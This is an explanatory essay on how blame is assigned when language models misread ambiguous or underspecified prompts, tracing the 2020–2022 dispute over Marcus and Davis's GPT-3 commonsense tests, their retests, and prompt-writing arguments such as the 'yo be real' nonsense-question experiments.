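# Who is at fault when a language model misreads an ambiguous prompt

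## What an ambiguous prompt is and what fault can mean

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, take instructions in ordinary language. The text a user types is called the prompt, and it can go wrong in the same ways as other messages. The model may answer a question the user did not mean, avoid the question, or treat an earnest request as a joke. Some people then blame whoever wrote the prompt, some blame the model, and others blame both. The dispute took shape in 2020 over tests of OpenAI's GPT-3 model and returned in February 2026 over a one-line question about a car wash.

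People misread each other's requests too. In *What the gardener ruining my shrubs illustrates about prompting LLMs*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan describes texting a gardener to "cut back the shrubs" while travelling and listening to a podcast, without putting much thought into the wording. He wanted the overgrowth trimmed slightly, but the gardener thought he wanted much more removed and, by Carrigan's account, decimated the shrubs. Carrigan blamed himself because his request was vague and easy to misinterpret. He thinks many users of language models write similarly vague requests and then blame the machine.

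### What a prompt can leave open

An ambiguous prompt is one that a competent reader could take in more than one way. Philosophers of language define ambiguity more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) reserves the term for expressions with more than one meaning, such as "bat", and separates it from vagueness, where a single meaning has unclear boundaries, as with "bald". By that standard, "cut back" may not be ambiguous, because it may have only one meaning, to make smaller by cutting, which leaves the amount open. This distinction matters little for the question of fault. Two sensible people read the same four words and pictured quite different gardens, so the words were ambiguous in the looser everyday sense, which the encyclopedia also records.

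A word with two meanings doesn't by itself make a prompt ambiguous. "Duck" can be a noun or a verb, but "I want to see you duck" has only one reading because the grammar rules out the bird. Context can also rule out a meaning. "Tell me about Mercury" could refer to the planet or the Roman god on its own, but after three questions about Venus's atmosphere it almost certainly refers to the planet.

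An underspecified prompt has a clear meaning but leaves out some of the user's requirements. If Carrigan had asked the gardener to take ten centimetres off every shrub, the gardener would have known exactly how much to cut but not whether to take the clippings away. "Write a toast for my sister's wedding" is also underspecified. The request is clear, but it leaves out that the toast should last two minutes and that the groom's first marriage is off limits.

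*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes in its survey of earlier work that linguists have long treated underspecification as a common feature of human language. Most of it is not careless, and conversation would be tedious without it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man orders filet mignon without saying whether he wants it cooked. He would be annoyed to get it raw in a restaurant, but not at a butcher's.

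An unstated constraint is a fact that the prompt does not mention but that any workable answer must respect. Suppose Carrigan's garden had a locked gate and he had taken the only key with him on his travels. The job would have been impossible even if his text had been perfectly precise about the shrubs. A prompt to a language model can have the same problem, as in "I need a certified copy of my passport. The copy shop next door is cheap and the notary is across town. Where should I go?" If the copy shop cannot certify documents, its price is irrelevant.

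The copy shop comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, who also mention a nearby pharmacy that cannot fill the prescription. They sort such constraints into five families:

- an object has to be at the destination (the car wash question belongs here);
- the means cannot do the job;
- a precondition fails;
- the service is not on offer;
- a necessary step or time window has gone by.

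The constraint can depend on a single word. In one of the researchers' scenarios, the object is a couch, which is too heavy to carry. When they changed only the word "couch" to "lamp", raters preferred the opposite action.

The source of the missing information differs from case to case. Only Carrigan knew how much shrub he wanted to keep, and only the bride's family knows about the first marriage. But a reader might know what a copy shop can certify without knowing anything about the user. People who agree about who is at fault in the gardener's case can therefore disagree about the copy shop case.

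Researchers use "ambiguous" in different ways. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues study uncertainty about which task the user has in mind. They set aside sentences such as "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", where the task is clear (say whose phone it is) but the sentence doesn't contain the answer. Most disputes over prompts involve uncertainty about the task.

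### Failed replies, from base models and chat models

Suppose someone types, "My smoke alarm has started talking at night. How do I make it stop?" Some alarms do talk, usually to announce a low battery. The user only wants to stop the announcements, but a model might misread the question and explain how to take the alarm down for good.

Or the model might remark on the importance of fire safety. This is an evasive answer, a reply that changes the subject, hedges or refuses instead of answering the question. Hedging can look like diligence. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, could be "overly deferential" and give several possible answers even where the context made one of them clear. A clarifying question also postpones the answer, but the model asks it to find out which reading the user means so that it can answer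 correctly.

The model might also mistake the user's serious prompt for the first line of a ghost story and continue the story. A joke about haunted appliances would be the same kind of failure.

Whether the ghost story is a defect depends on the kind of model that wrote it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two phases of training. In pre-training, the model gets the beginnings of documents (books, news articles, code, forum threads) and learns to predict what comes next. A base model, such as GPT-3 in 2020, has had only this training. In post-training, the company trains the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging inaccurate or harmful ones. The result is a chat model. The ghost story is a mistake if a chat model wrote it, but a reasonable continuation if a base model did, since many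 ghost stories begin the way the prompt does and nothing in the base model's training singled out answering questions as the thing to do.

Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the press an example in January 2022. As Kahn (2022) reports it in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well continue with "Please explain climate change to a six-year old" and more requests like it. A web page with one such request may well have a list of them. According to Axios, InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

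Even a plainly wrong answer can be a good continuation. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, point out that good textbooks include wrong answers to explain why they are wrong. They found such passages in a public training corpus, including one on a common mistake with supply and demand. A base model given a question followed by the word "Answer" may therefore produce an incorrect answer and then explain the error. Chan and colleagues conclude that correctness is a fair measure of chat models but not of base models.

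This is a position paper, and the line is probably less clean than its conclusion suggests. Marks and colleagues note that a base model works as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt is written as a dialogue, for instance after fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant behaves helpfully. So a user can get answers from a base model, but has to do in the prompt some of the work that post-training does for the user of a chat model.

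### Senses of fault

"Fault" is hardly more precise than "cut back". The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart showed that the related word "responsible" has several meanings with a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer quotes in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers, meaning that it was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions, and the courts held him responsible, meaning liable. He always said that the winter storms were responsible. In *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, Vincent distinguishes six such concepts and traces several common sources of dispute to them. Arguments about prompts mostly concern three questions.

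In one sense, to be at fault is to have caused the failure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket that was responsible for a car breaking down, though nobody blames the gasket. A model can be at fault in this sense whether or not it is the sort of thing that deserves blame. The encyclopedia's simple answer is that normal human adults are the sort of creature that deserves it.

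Fault can also mean what the failure shows about the model's ability, which depends on whether a capable reader would have done better. The experiment by Tamkin and colleagues includes cases where such a reader would have done better and cases where they would not. People and models had to label sentences X or Y, and every sentence had two features that might decide the label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place. Two labelled examples did not reveal which feature counted, so only the instruction could make that clear.

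When the instruction did not name the feature, people and many of the models scored about 50%, which is chance, although people did identify one of the six features, negation, without help. Chance scores here are not evidence of poor reading, because the prompt did not contain the answer. When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on all but one task and OpenAI's two best models with feedback training came close, while a base model of GPT-3's size did poorly. That result does count against the base model, and its size evidently did not solve the problem. OpenAI's researchers had already observed in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that bigger models are not inherently better at following a user's intent.

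But it is unclear which ability was missing. OpenAI suggests in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that its further training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to reach by prompting. It reasons that this training, which used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pre-training, could teach the model little that was new. If so, GPT-3 sometimes failed only because the prompt had not drawn out what it could do. OpenAI offers this as one way of thinking about the process, and it was describing its own product.

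The remaining question is who should change something to prevent the next failure. This is a question about duties, such as a doctor's duty to prescribe the right drug and a patient's duty to take it correctly. Someone can have such a duty even if they didn't cause the previous failure.

In the gardener's case, the three questions can point to different people. Carrigan caused the damage, if his own account is right. The gardener's cutting was also a cause, but people pick the cause that seems to have been out of order, and Carrigan picks his own text. The question of ability is about the gardener, and there is little evidence against him. He may be perfectly able to do a light trim. If nearly all his clients use "cut back" to mean a light trim, he reads clients badly, but we can't tell from Carrigan's story how they use it.

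There is a decent argument that the gardener should change. He presumably takes instructions from many people, and he cannot put a branch back. If he made a habit of asking "how far down?", he would protect every garden he works in, whereas Carrigan's new care with words protects only one. But Carrigan was the only person who knew what he wanted, and he could have conveyed it in a few more words. A person could accept that Carrigan caused the loss and still think, without contradiction, that the gardener should change his ways.

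If the gardener worked for a firm that told its staff never to bother customers with questions, some of the fault, in the sense of who should change, would move to the firm. Carrigan's story has no such firm, but every chat model has an equivalent in its developer, the company that trains it.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired people to write examples of good replies and rank the model's outputs, and its researchers gave them written instructions. A developer's decisions, made before the user types anything, therefore partly determine whether a chat model tends to guess, ask or hedge. Developers have also said that working out what users mean is partly their job. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Axios that it would be increasingly important for AI systems to follow their operators' intentions, "stated and unstated".

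There may be a fourth party, the application builder. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) uses the more ambiguous term "developer" for people who build applications on someone else's model and write standing instructions for it, which can run to thousands of words. The paper cites a trip adviser built on a language model that suggested activities without mentioning their prerequisites. A tourist who followed such a suggestion had neither trained the model nor written its standing instructions, and may have asked a clear question.

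## The dispute over GPT-3's answers, 2020 to 2022

In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked GPT-3, then still a base model, in MIT Technology Review. Their article, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, argued that GPT-3 wrote fluent English but had a poor grasp of the world. Some readers blamed the prompts. Marcus and Davis had posted online every prompt they tried, so people could argue about specific sentences.

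### The 157 runs

Marcus and Davis (2020) list 157 runs of short prompts in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, most of them unfinished stories for GPT-3 to continue. In one, someone wants to post an eight-inch china plate but has only a five-inch box. OpenAI had not given the two researchers access to GPT-3, so a colleague who had it, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them.

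Nearly every prompt was run twice, once at a temperature of 0 and once at 0.7, the setting Summers-Stay preferred. At 0, the model always picks the most probable continuation, while at 0.7 chance plays a part. Marcus and Davis called a continuation a success if it was reasonable, a failure if it was clearly unreasonable, and flawed if it was nearly right or barely possible. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed continuations, and described these numbers as "essentially meaningless".

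They were right about that. They had written the prompts to be hard and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on some version of GPT-3. They dropped any prompt the game answered reasonably, and kept no record of how many they dropped. One blogger pointed out that if the game and GPT-3 had been identical, the list would have contained only failures. There could have been a hundred unrecorded successes for every recorded failure. The 71 successes are therefore better evidence of how GPT-3 differed from the game than of how often it went wrong.

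The screening also affected the wording of the prompts. AI Dungeon works better in the second person, so many prompts begin with something like "You are having a small dinner party", a style more typical of text adventures than of advice columns or exam papers. GPT-3 therefore often received a prompt in the style of a game, and Marcus and Davis judged the continuation by what would happen in real life.

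At least one failure came from a slip that no human reader would notice. A prompt about jury selection (sixty candidates, 38 released) ended with a stray blank space, and GPT-3 produced inconsistent numbers. Without the space, it correctly gave 22. The prompt was at fault in the sense that it caused the error, but GPT-3 was a poor reader if a trailing space could stop it from subtracting correctly. Marcus and Davis themselves called it "ridiculously sensitive" to such things.

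### The clothes at the dry cleaner's

In one prompt, the writer said they had dropped some clothes off at the dry cleaner's the day before and hadn't picked them up yet. The prompt ended, "Where are my clothes?" GPT-3 continued, "I have a lot of clothes."

Marcus and Davis graded this a failure. They wrote that GPT-3 was "evading the question" and had failed to keep track of where things were. Marcus had already reported that GPT-2, the previous model, had the same problem with the same question.

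A commenter on a programmers' forum thought the charge of evasion showed a basic misunderstanding, because GPT-3 predicts text and the most likely text after a question isn't always an answer. Another commenter imagined asking a person to continue several passages, including one that ended in a question. It would hardly be strange, the commenter said, if the person wrote something other than the answer, since people often don't answer their own questions in the next sentence.

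So "evading", at least, is the wrong word. GPT-3 could evade the question only if it was supposed to answer it, and neither the prompt nor its training had established that. That doesn't make the reply good. "Where are my clothes? I have a lot of clothes" would be an odd pair of sentences in a diary or a novel too.

The temperature may explain some of the oddness. Summers-Stay ran this prompt only once, at temperature 0, where GPT-3 often repeated the prompt or its own output. Marcus and Davis noticed this repetition and did not count it against the model. GPT-3 also generates text one piece at a time. If "I" was the most likely first word of the next sentence, as it easily could be in a first-person passage, GPT-3 would have started with it and could not have started with "at the dry cleaner's". This is a guess, and a single run can't confirm it.

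So the test is very weak evidence about whether GPT-3 could work out where the clothes were. A fairer version would have made an answer the natural continuation of the prompt, for instance by opening with two or three other questions and their answers, as one of the forum's commenters recommended.

### The lawyer's bathing suit

In the second case, "you" are a defence lawyer getting dressed for court. Your suit trousers are badly stained, but your bathing suit is clean and stylish. It is expensive French couture, a birthday present from Isabel. The prompt ends mid-sentence with "You decide that you should wear". GPT-3 completed the sentence with the bathing suit at both settings. At temperature 0, it added that a bailiff met the lawyer at the courthouse and led the way to the courtroom.

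MIT Technology Review presented this as a failure of social reasoning. Marcus and Davis thought the remark that the bathing suit was clean had led GPT-3 to treat it as a real alternative to a suit. They argued that no actual lawyer would consider it, that the bailiff would probably refuse entry, and that the judge might find the lawyer in contempt. In the full list, though, they wrote that no lawyer would consider it "except as a fantasy".

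The critics thought the prompt was a fantasy. They saw no reason for a story to mention the bathing suit, let alone Isabel and the French couture, unless the lawyer was going to wear it. One forum commenter thought the passage read like fiction or a joke and that GPT-3 had continued it in the same tone. Another said the prompt sounded like the beginning of somebody's dream.

Surge AI, which supplies human evaluations to developers of language models, later gave the unfinished passage to 15 of its workers. By its count, seven had the lawyer wear trousers, six chose the bathing suit and two avoided the choice. The six seem to include an answer in which the lawyer tries to get the hearing postponed and goes swimming instead. The sample is small, and the company was advertising its services, but the results show that the prompt is ambiguous, since competent readers can take it either way.

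Most of the people who sent the lawyer to court in swimwear joked about the likely scandal. One hoped it would keep the jury's mind off the evidence, and another expected coverage on a gossip site. The bailiff in GPT-3's continuation, however, doesn't react. That could be deadpan comedy or ignorance of courtrooms, and we can't tell which from the two sentences.

### Surreal prompts and their grades

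The blogger who had objected to the screening also complained more broadly that Marcus and Davis described surreal situations and then marked GPT-3 down for surreal continuations. In one prompt, a diner with a bowl of cold tomato soup and no spoon tries to drink the soup using a pair of eyeglasses. In GPT-3's continuation, the diner asks a neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis called this a failure because nobody in a restaurant does that, and the blogger replied that nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either.

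The list supports the complaint well. Marcus and Davis failed GPT-3 for a non sequitur when it continued a story about a cat at a mouse hole with a pig hit by a car. They passed it when a story about two people on a beach jumped to a woman called Carla, calling that jump mild and "certainly possible". The pig is perhaps a bigger jump than Carla, but the grades depended on that difference, which is a matter of taste.

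Marcus and Davis graded every answer in the list against a reference reading, the interpretation that a test counts as correct, which they chose themselves. Sometimes the prompt only weakly supports their choice. In one prompt, seven people go to a party, Betty and Charlie get bored, and Ezra and Flip go out for beer. When Marcus and Davis repeated the test in 2022, they accepted "Amy, David, and George" as the people still at the party. But the prompt does not state that Betty and Charlie went home, and people often stay at parties when they are bored.

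But one commenter objected that if a strange continuation is fine whenever the prompt might have been fiction, then any output is fine. Another imagined a company defending a customer service bot that tells people to go away by saying the bot was making performance art. This is a real problem for the critics, because their defence works only when the continuation suits the kind of text they say the prompt belongs to, and many of the failures don't suit any kind. In one prompt, the owner of 15 trophies on a shelf sells five and then adds a new one. GPT-3 wrote that this left "a total of 15 trophies on the shelf". Nothing in the prompt suggests a joke, and the answer doesn't work as one.

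### Why the kind of text matters

What is likely to come next in a text depends on what kind of text it is. After a question in a quiz book, an answer is likely. After the same question in a novel, a slammed door might be. The prompt rarely states which it is, so a good prediction has to allow for several possibilities at once:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(kind | prompt) × P(continuation | kind, prompt)

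The probability of a continuation is a sum over the kinds of text that the prompt might come from. Each kind's term is the probability that the prompt is of that kind times the probability of the continuation if it is.

This example of the lawyer prompt uses invented numbers and only two kinds of text. Passages that open with a lawyer dressing for court are comic stories 30% of the time and factual accounts 70% of the time. The detail about the clean, stylish bathing suit appears in 2% of the comic stories and 0.1% of the factual accounts. The comic reading then gets a weight of 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, and the factual reading gets 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0007. Dividing 0.006 by the total of 0.0067 gives about 0.90, so the detail raises the probability of the comic reading from 30% to about 90%, even though it is rare in comic stories too.

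If the lawyer goes on to wear the bathing suit in 60% of such comic stories and 2% of such factual accounts, the formula gives 0.90 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.02, or about 54%. Even a predictor that accurately modeled how lawyers dress would put this lawyer in the bathing suit more often than not.

A few words of introduction could reverse the result. If the prompt first announced a quiz on courtroom etiquette, the starting probability of a comic story might be only 1%. With the other numbers unchanged, the comic reading would end up at about 17% and the bathing suit at about 12%.

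The calculation shows that the bathing suit can be explained without assuming that GPT-3 was ignorant of courtrooms. It does not show that GPT-3's probabilities were sensible, because the formula holds for any consistent predictor, good or bad. GPT-3 also did not have to keep a list of genres in its network to satisfy the formula. The calculation bears on fault because it separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of training. Whoever writes the prompt controls the evidence about what kind of text it is, and training determines what the model does with that evidence.

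If this explanation is right, changing the apparent kind of text should change the answer, even when the facts stay the same. Marcus and Davis gave an example themselves. In their grape-juice prompt, "you" absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell anything because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead," presumably because the cold and the absentmindedness belong in a story about poison. When the researchers rewrote the passage as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly called the drink safe. They were unimpressed, since nobody can know in advance which wording will work.

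In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) found the same pattern in a newer version of GPT-3. He gave it a prompt Marcus had used on GPT-2, "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", and the model continued with Spanish and went on to describe a proud Latina in law enforcement. Marcus had expected English. Alexander sided with the model, because Americans don't normally tell each other that they are fluent in English, and "nobody told GPT-3 to view this as a logical reasoning problem". When he asked instead for the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model answered English. Surge AI gave Marcus's original prompt to five people, and only two named English.

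In another prompt, Marcus described some keys left in a pub and asked where they were "now". The newer model answered that they were in a purse. When Alexander rewrote the prompt with a "Q" before the question and an "A" for the answer, the model answered that they were on the table in the bar. This was close to the fairer test that nobody ran on the dry-cleaner prompt in 2020, though it came two years later and used a different model.

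Summers-Stay, who had run the original tests, likened GPT-3 to an improv actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever he doesn't know. MIT Technology Review printed this as a warning, because nobody should take medical advice from an actor playing a doctor. But the comparison also supports the other side of the dispute, since an actor who is given a comic scene and plays it as comedy hasn't made a mistake.

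### The 2022 retests

Alexander also reran six of the failed prompts from the 2020 article. He counted four clear successes and gave the answer to the lawyer prompt half a point, for a total of 4.5 out of 6. He took this as a sign that such mistakes would continue to disappear as models grew larger.

Davis and Marcus (2022) responded in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* by repeating the whole set. They ran each of the 80 prompts once on text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 then open to the public, at a temperature of 0.7. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, a success rate of 50%, up from 45%. They agreed that the new model gave far fewer bizarre answers and mostly stuck to the subject, but on a strict scale they saw only a slight improvement.

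The six prompts that Alexander chose did as follows.

| Prompt | 2020, temperature 0 | 2020, temperature 0.7 | Davis and Marcus, 2022 | Alexander, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | failure | failure | flawed | success |
| Table wider than the doorway | failure | success | success | success |
| Lawyer's bathing suit | failure | failure | failure | half credit |
| A top for Jack, who has one | failure | failure | one failure, one success (two wordings) | no credit |
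| Clothes at the dry cleaner's | failure | not run | success | success |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | success | failure | success | success |

Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had biased his test by using only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could find improvement but never deterioration. The objection is sound, and the table strengthens it. GPT-3 had already handled the doorway and cigarette prompts in 2020 at one of the two settings, but the article had printed only the run that failed. A later success on either prompt may therefore be due to chance.

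Their own example of deterioration has a similar weakness. In it, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 answered seven in 2020 and five in 2022, but the first run was at temperature 0 and the second at 0.7, so the wrong answer could have been chance. The full set of prompts was also skewed, because the version of GPT-3 inside AI Dungeon had already failed every one of them. A different model would probably score somewhat better on such a set even if it were no better overall. A gain of five percentage points on 80 single runs is hard to interpret either way.

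The lawyer prompt shows how much the scores depended on the graders. Alexander got almost the same reply as Davis and Marcus: the lawyer decides to wear the bathing suit, which would not normally be appropriate, but the court might be understanding. Alexander gave half credit because the model had followed the direction of the story and had identified the suit as a bad idea. Davis and Marcus gave none. Their version of the reply also included the suggestion that a judge might relax the dress code in hot weather, which they found wholly implausible. The reply reads like the end of a comic sentence followed by legal advice.

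The prompt about Jack's top goes back to Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis, in which a friend warns against buying Jack a top because he already has one and "will make you take it back". Alexander's model wrote that Jack "will like a bottom", which makes sense if a top is a piece of clothing. Alexander called this "the top prompt" in his post and, on rereading, twice misread his own phrase as meaning the first prompt on the page. He left the wording in as a reminder not to feel superior.

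The answer to the dry-cleaner question changed most clearly. In 2022 the model replied, "Your clothes are at the dry cleaners." Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), calls the newer version InstructGPT, and the obvious explanation for the change is that version's further training. The user's words were the same, but the model was now supposed to answer questions, so if it had replied "I have a lot of clothes" this time, the charge of evasion would have been fair.

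Marcus raised another possible explanation, which was that OpenAI kept its training data secret and might have added his published examples to it. Alexander had tried to rule this out when he retested Marcus's older GPT-2 prompts by checking each one against a similar example of his own. The concern grew the longer the prompts were online. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that GPT-4 succeeded on 15 of Marcus's problems that had exposed failures in GPT-3, but some of them had been on the web for more than two years by then.

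Marcus mainly replied that newer models did better on particular examples but the general problem remained. He argued that they had been trained on more text but still had no model of the world, so he and Davis could keep making them fail. Alexander doubted that such failures could show that something was missing. In a second post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he describes asking a five-year-old the same questions. The child scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. One child's score, marked by Alexander himself, is weak evidence. But his argument doesn't depend on the exact score, because five-year-olds do get such questions wrong and nobody concludes from this that they have no model of the world.

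### The café full of bees

The same disagreement came up in an online discussion in 2022, this time about a detail the model ignored. One participant predicted that language models would miss a rare but important cue in otherwise ordinary text. His test was a restaurant review that praised the tea, the club sandwich and the friendly service of a cute little shop, but said in the middle that the place was "Entirely full of bees." He expected a human to mention the bees in the next review and the model to leave them out.

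A second participant tried it on text-davinci-002 and named the café "Bees and Tea". One of the generated reviews praised the bee theme. The proposer thought the name gave too much away, so they changed it to "Green Street Cafe" and made the opening review five stars. In three attempts no reviewer mentioned a bee, and one found the place "pretty empty". The second participant conceded that GPT-3 had been fooled.

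Other readers were less sure. One would not have mentioned bees either, and assumed that the first customer had seen a few and exaggerated. Another thought the line was a joke, and rewrote it to sound serious. The new version was a one-star review of the café, which said that a nest had fallen from the rafters, the whole family had been stung and the son had gone to the emergency room.

The proposer then made a partial concession. He suggested that in reviews scraped from the web, one stray sentence usually tells you nothing about what the next reviewer will write. People give it more weight because they know that someone has typed it into GPT-3 on purpose. In terms of the formula, the tester and the model start from different probabilities, because the model has learned how often real reviews contain a throwaway joke, while the tester knows that this review is a test.

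GPT-3 thus lost marks for building on an odd detail in the courtroom prompt, the swimwear, and for ignoring one in the café prompt, the bees. A reader who took both passages as reports of real events would have done better on each, since judges object to swimwear and customers would complain about a swarm of bees. The two sides disagreed about whether the passages should be read that way. When someone later gave the café prompt to GPT-4, three of its four reviews mentioned the bees, including one that took them as a sign of the café's commitment to sustainability.

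## The case that the user is at fault

Alexander got the right answer about the keys in the pub by rewording the question. In 2020, another blogger had based a general argument on fixes like this. After spending a week that June getting GPT-3 to write poems, puns and parodies, he wrote an essay that gave advice on writing prompts and criticized careless testers. He said that people had often shown him a failure of GPT-3 and he had demonstrated that "the failure was their own".

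### What a failed prompt proves

The essay's central claim is that sampling, or having the model generate text, can prove that a model contains some piece of knowledge but can't prove that it lacks it. If someone asks GPT-3 how many eyes a horse has and it starts a knock-knock joke, that is poor evidence of ignorance about horses, because GPT-3 may have treated the question as the opening of a joke. If another prompt gets the answer "two", the information was already in the network, since rewording a prompt doesn't change the network. The blogger therefore wanted testers to ask whether any prompt works.

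Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. What GPT-3 writes depends on the prompt and on settings such as the temperature, as well as on what it learned in training.
2. The same knowledge can show up under one prompt and not under another.
3. A right answer shows that the model has the knowledge, provided that neither luck nor a hint in the prompt explains it.
4. A wrong answer shows only that this prompt, at these settings, did not bring the knowledge out.
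5. Nobody can try every prompt.

It follows that no series of failures strictly proves a model unable to do something.

The proviso about luck matters because repeated guessing can easily produce a right answer. If a tester answers a yes-or-no question by flipping a coin, and flips again for each of up to four rewordings, theuninformed guesses will include at least one right answer with probability 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97%. Repeated failures can be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, but they can't prove it. If a capable model would pass any reasonable prompt 70% of the time, it would fail ten independent ones in a row with probability 0.3^10, about six in a million.

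The essay allows that the user may be at fault. When GPT-3 went wrong, the essay's author first suspected a bad prompt, too small an input limit, random sampling, or the encoding that splits words into chunks before GPT-3 processes them. He considered that language models might be unable to do the task only after ruling these out.

### From the failed prompt to the user

The user is at fault only if a different prompt would have worked, the user could have found it with reasonable effort, and finding it was the user's job. The first condition is not enough by itself, because a model can have an ability that no ordinary user could be expected to bring out.

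The essay's comparison of prompts to programs is meant to support the case against the user, because people usually suspect the programmer when a program does the wrong thing. The essay describes writing prompts as a new kind of programming, in which people use ordinary language to tell GPT-3 what to do. It quotes Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating machines, who was baffled when members of Parliament asked whether his machine would give right answers if someone put in the wrong figures.

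But GPT-3's users often could not look up what a prompt would do, as a programmer can with a command. By the essay's own account, GPT-3 got much better at arithmetic when the numbers had commas. It translated French worse after ten sample translations than after none, apparently because it treated the samples as a story to continue. That surprised the blogger, who is an expert, so it seems harsh to blame users for not foreseeing it. Nor are users responsible for the encoding, which OpenAI chose.

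Some of his advice is just ordinary consideration for a reader. He suggested imagining that a stranger had emailed you the prompt with no explanation, and asking whether you would take it for a joke or spam. He also warned against irrelevant details, because readers assume details are there for a reason. By this standard, Marcus and Davis bear some of the blame for the model's answer about Isabel's French bathing suit, but hardly any for its answer about the clothes at the dry cleaner's, since most people who were emailed the second prompt would at least understand the question.

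The blogger also compared testing GPT-3 to giving a child an IQ test. A trained examiner tries to build rapport and watches for signs that the child is frightened, bored or not a native speaker. A child can easily fail the test on purpose but can hardly ace it by accident. If the child dislikes the examiner, the score means little, and the blogger thought presenting it as meaningful would be malpractice.

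This is a good argument against careless testers. Examiners have a duty to be careful because other people will rely on the score, and Marcus and Davis had published theirs. But someone who asks a child where the scissors are isn't giving a test and has no duty to build rapport first. Most people who type a question into a chat model are in the same position. The analogy supports the conclusion about ability much better than it supports blaming users in general.

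### "Yo be real"

In 2020 Kevin Lacker found that GPT-3 answered simple factual questions well but also answered nonsense questions as if they made sense. For example, it wrote that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that the fault lay in the text before the questions. He added an introduction describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples. This worked on the questions he tried.

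In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Arram Sabeti tested whether that was luck by adding more examples of both nonsense and sensible questions and setting the temperature to 0. GPT-3 recognised 14 of 15 nonsense questions and treated 29 of 36 sensible ones as sensible. Five of its seven errors on the sensible ones were on questions that nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast the day she met Caesar.

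The score slightly overstates how well GPT-3 did. GPT-3 at first dismissed a question about how a hard drive works, apparently because every example beginning with "How" had been nonsense. Sabeti added two sensible "How" questions to the prompt and counted the corrected answer. The score also leaves out eight sensible questions that he made by rewriting nonsense examples from the prompt. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to six of them. For instance, the prompt included "Where do rocks learn to play piano?" as an example of nonsense, and GPT-3 gave that reply when he asked where people learn to play piano.

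So Lacker's questions did not show that GPT-3 was unable to tell sense from nonsense. But GPT-3 had also learned from the examples to treat mentions of rainbows and pianos as signs of nonsense, which is not quite the same as the general ability to recognize nonsense that Sabeti was looking for.

The same dispute arose again in 2022, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender reported in The Economist that GPT-3 gave solemn answers to absurd questions, which they saw as a sign of "mind-boggling hollowness". One question asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, which is less absurd than it sounds, since a refugee walked through nearly all of the Channel Tunnel in 2015. A reader tried the questions on text-davinci-002 with an introduction that allowed the reply "yo be real", using coin flips to mix them with real questions, and reported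 that GPT-3 reliably told the two kinds apart.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter objected that the introduction had made the task much easier by warning about nonsense questions. Such questions are rare in ordinary text, perhaps one in 10,000, and the warning might raise the probability to one in three. Both figures are guesses. On these figures, to become 80% sure that a question is nonsense, a reader who starts at one in 10,000 needs evidence about 40,000 times as likely to come from a nonsense question as from a sensible one. A reader who starts at one in three needs evidence only eight times as likely, and a simple clue might be enough, such as words from two unrelated subjects in one sentence.

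Ernest Davis (2022) also suspected that GPT-3 was separating the ordinary from the unusual, and that it would answer "yo be real" to meaningful questions if they were odd enough. He thought the prompt was flawed too, because people say such things in reply to nonsense but also to questions that nobody could expect them to answer. So he gave GPT-3 three choices: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question it couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. He included an example of each, then asked about 25 questions and reported them all.

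GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to three meaningful questions, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when Davis asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the Iliad. It did dismiss a question about the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster. Of its seven actual answers, five were right. Davis concluded that it sorted the questions better than chance but not reliably, and noted that the sample was small.

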